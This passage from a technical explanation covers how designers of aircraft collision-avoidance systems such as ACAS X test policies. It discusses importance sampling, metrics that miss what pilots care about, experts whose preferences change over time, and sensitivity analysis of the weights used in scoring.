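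The tests must also be large enough to estimate the collision rate precisely. In the same chapter, 10,000 simulated encounters produced only three collisions, so the standard error was 58% of the estimated rate. To separate policies A and B by two standard errors, designers would need about 1.2 million ordinary encounters for each policy. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each result a correspondingly smaller weight. In the chapter's example, it produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from ordinary sampling.

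### What if the score is missing a metric?

Much of this checking is arguably circular. The designers choose the metrics, tune the policy on them, and then use the same metrics to show that it has improved. If pilots dislike something that none of the metrics measures, neither the tuning nor the check will reveal it. An automatic search for failures doesn't solve the problem, because it can find only violations of rules that someone has written down.

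In the ACAS Xr test encounters with the smallest alerting zones, the system always kept the aircraft outside the protected zone, so it scored perfectly on that metric. But on average the aircraft passed within about 550 feet of each other horizontally, and the pilots said the RAs came so late that a slight delay or a wrong first move could have caused a serious loss of separation. They cared about the margin for error, which the metric didn't measure.

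The best check is to have experts look at the policy's behaviour and explain their objections, as the reviewers of ACAS X did in 2013. Designers can make these reviews more useful by showing typical encounters alongside the worst ones found by an automatic search. They can also track a few measurements that they deliberately leave out of the score, such as the largest turn or the number of times a resolution advisory switches between climbing and levelling off. If these get much worse while the score improves, the policy may be raising its score by doing worse on something the score doesn't count.

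None of this guarantees finding every important metric. Reviewers see a few hundred encounters at most, and a fault may appear only when the system meets traffic that nobody simulated. It is therefore worth continuing to collect pilots' reports after the system enters service and comparing their complaints with the list of metrics.

### What if the experts change their minds?

Another objection is that experts may not have stable preferences for the weights to match. If they would answer differently next month, a close fit to today's answers means little.

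The NLR study gives some reason for concern that pilots' judgements may be unstable. Pilots who watched ACAS Xu after the route guidance rated it as riskier than those who watched it first, apparently because they had something better to compare it with. The groups had only four and five people, so Stroeve and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Two of the nine pilots also changed their preferred map orientation for the route guidance between the first and second encounters.

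A changed answer isn't always a mistake, though. The NASA pilots had already used ACAS Xr's early-warning guidance in a simulator, but said they came to appreciate it only after relying on it in flight. Their later opinion seems more useful to a designer than their earlier one. Where possible, experts should gain experience with the system before they answer the comparisons that set the final weights.

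Designers can measure stability by repeating some comparisons after a few weeks, with the two policies in the opposite order. If experts make random mistakes at the same rate on every pair, the share of changed answers also shows how well any weights could predict them:

| Answers that change | Error rate per answer | Best possible prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10% | 90% |
| 32% | 20% | 80% |
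| 42% | 30% | 70% |

Weights that predict 78% of an expert's answers are therefore close to the best possible if the expert changes 32% of those answers, but could be improved if the expert changes only 18%.

The direction of the changes matters as well, because random mistakes should go both ways. If six answers change and all move towards the policy with fewer alerts, chance is an unlikely explanation, since six random changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. The designers should then ask what has changed the expert's mind, fit the weights to the new answers and see whether they select a different policy. For example, an expert whose safety weight drifts from 0.9 to 0.7 still prefers A to B, but one whose weight drifts from 0.6 to 0.5 no longer does.

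### Would other plausible weights choose a different policy?

*Sensitivity analysis* checks the optimised policy against all the uncertainty in the weights at once. It reuses the posterior draws that help designers decide when to stop asking questions. The computer counts how often each policy scores best across these draws and calculates how much is lost if the designers pick the wrong one.

Suppose the posterior for the safety weight is roughly normal, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A then beats B in 75% of the draws, and when B scores higher, the margin is usually small. Averaged over all the draws, choosing A gives a score only 0.009 worse than choosing the better policy in each draw, on a scale where both policies score about 1. Choosing B gives a score 0.049 worse. The designers can reasonably choose A despite this uncertainty, unless asking another question would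 take very little effort.

The same analysis should vary the assumptions that the posterior takes for granted:

| Assumption | Safety weight above which A beats B | Share of draws in which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.55 | 75% |
| NMAC rates 63% higher for both policies | 0.42 | 99% |
| Harm from alerts grows with the square of their rate | 0.71 | 9% |

In this example, changing the formula for alerts matters far more than the remaining uncertainty about the weight. Asking more questions to narrow the posterior would be a waste of time until the designers know whether each extra alert really does more harm than the last. (The table keeps the posterior fixed to isolate each effect. In a real analysis, the designers would refit the weights to the experts' answers under each formula, which might undo part of the change.)

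They should also repeat the analysis with each stakeholder's answers left out in turn. If nobody can justify the exact value of a target, they should repeat the analysis with that target set 10% higher and then 10% lower. All this takes little time because the computer only has to regrade the archived policies.

Regrading can't reveal policies that the search never tried. To check whether any of these would matter, the designers can run two short searches, with safety weights near the bottom and top of the plausible range, here about 0.47 and 0.73. If neither search finds a policy that would have changed the decision, the designers can be more confident in A. If one does, they can show the experts a specific pair of policies, and the answer will be more useful than another round of general questions.
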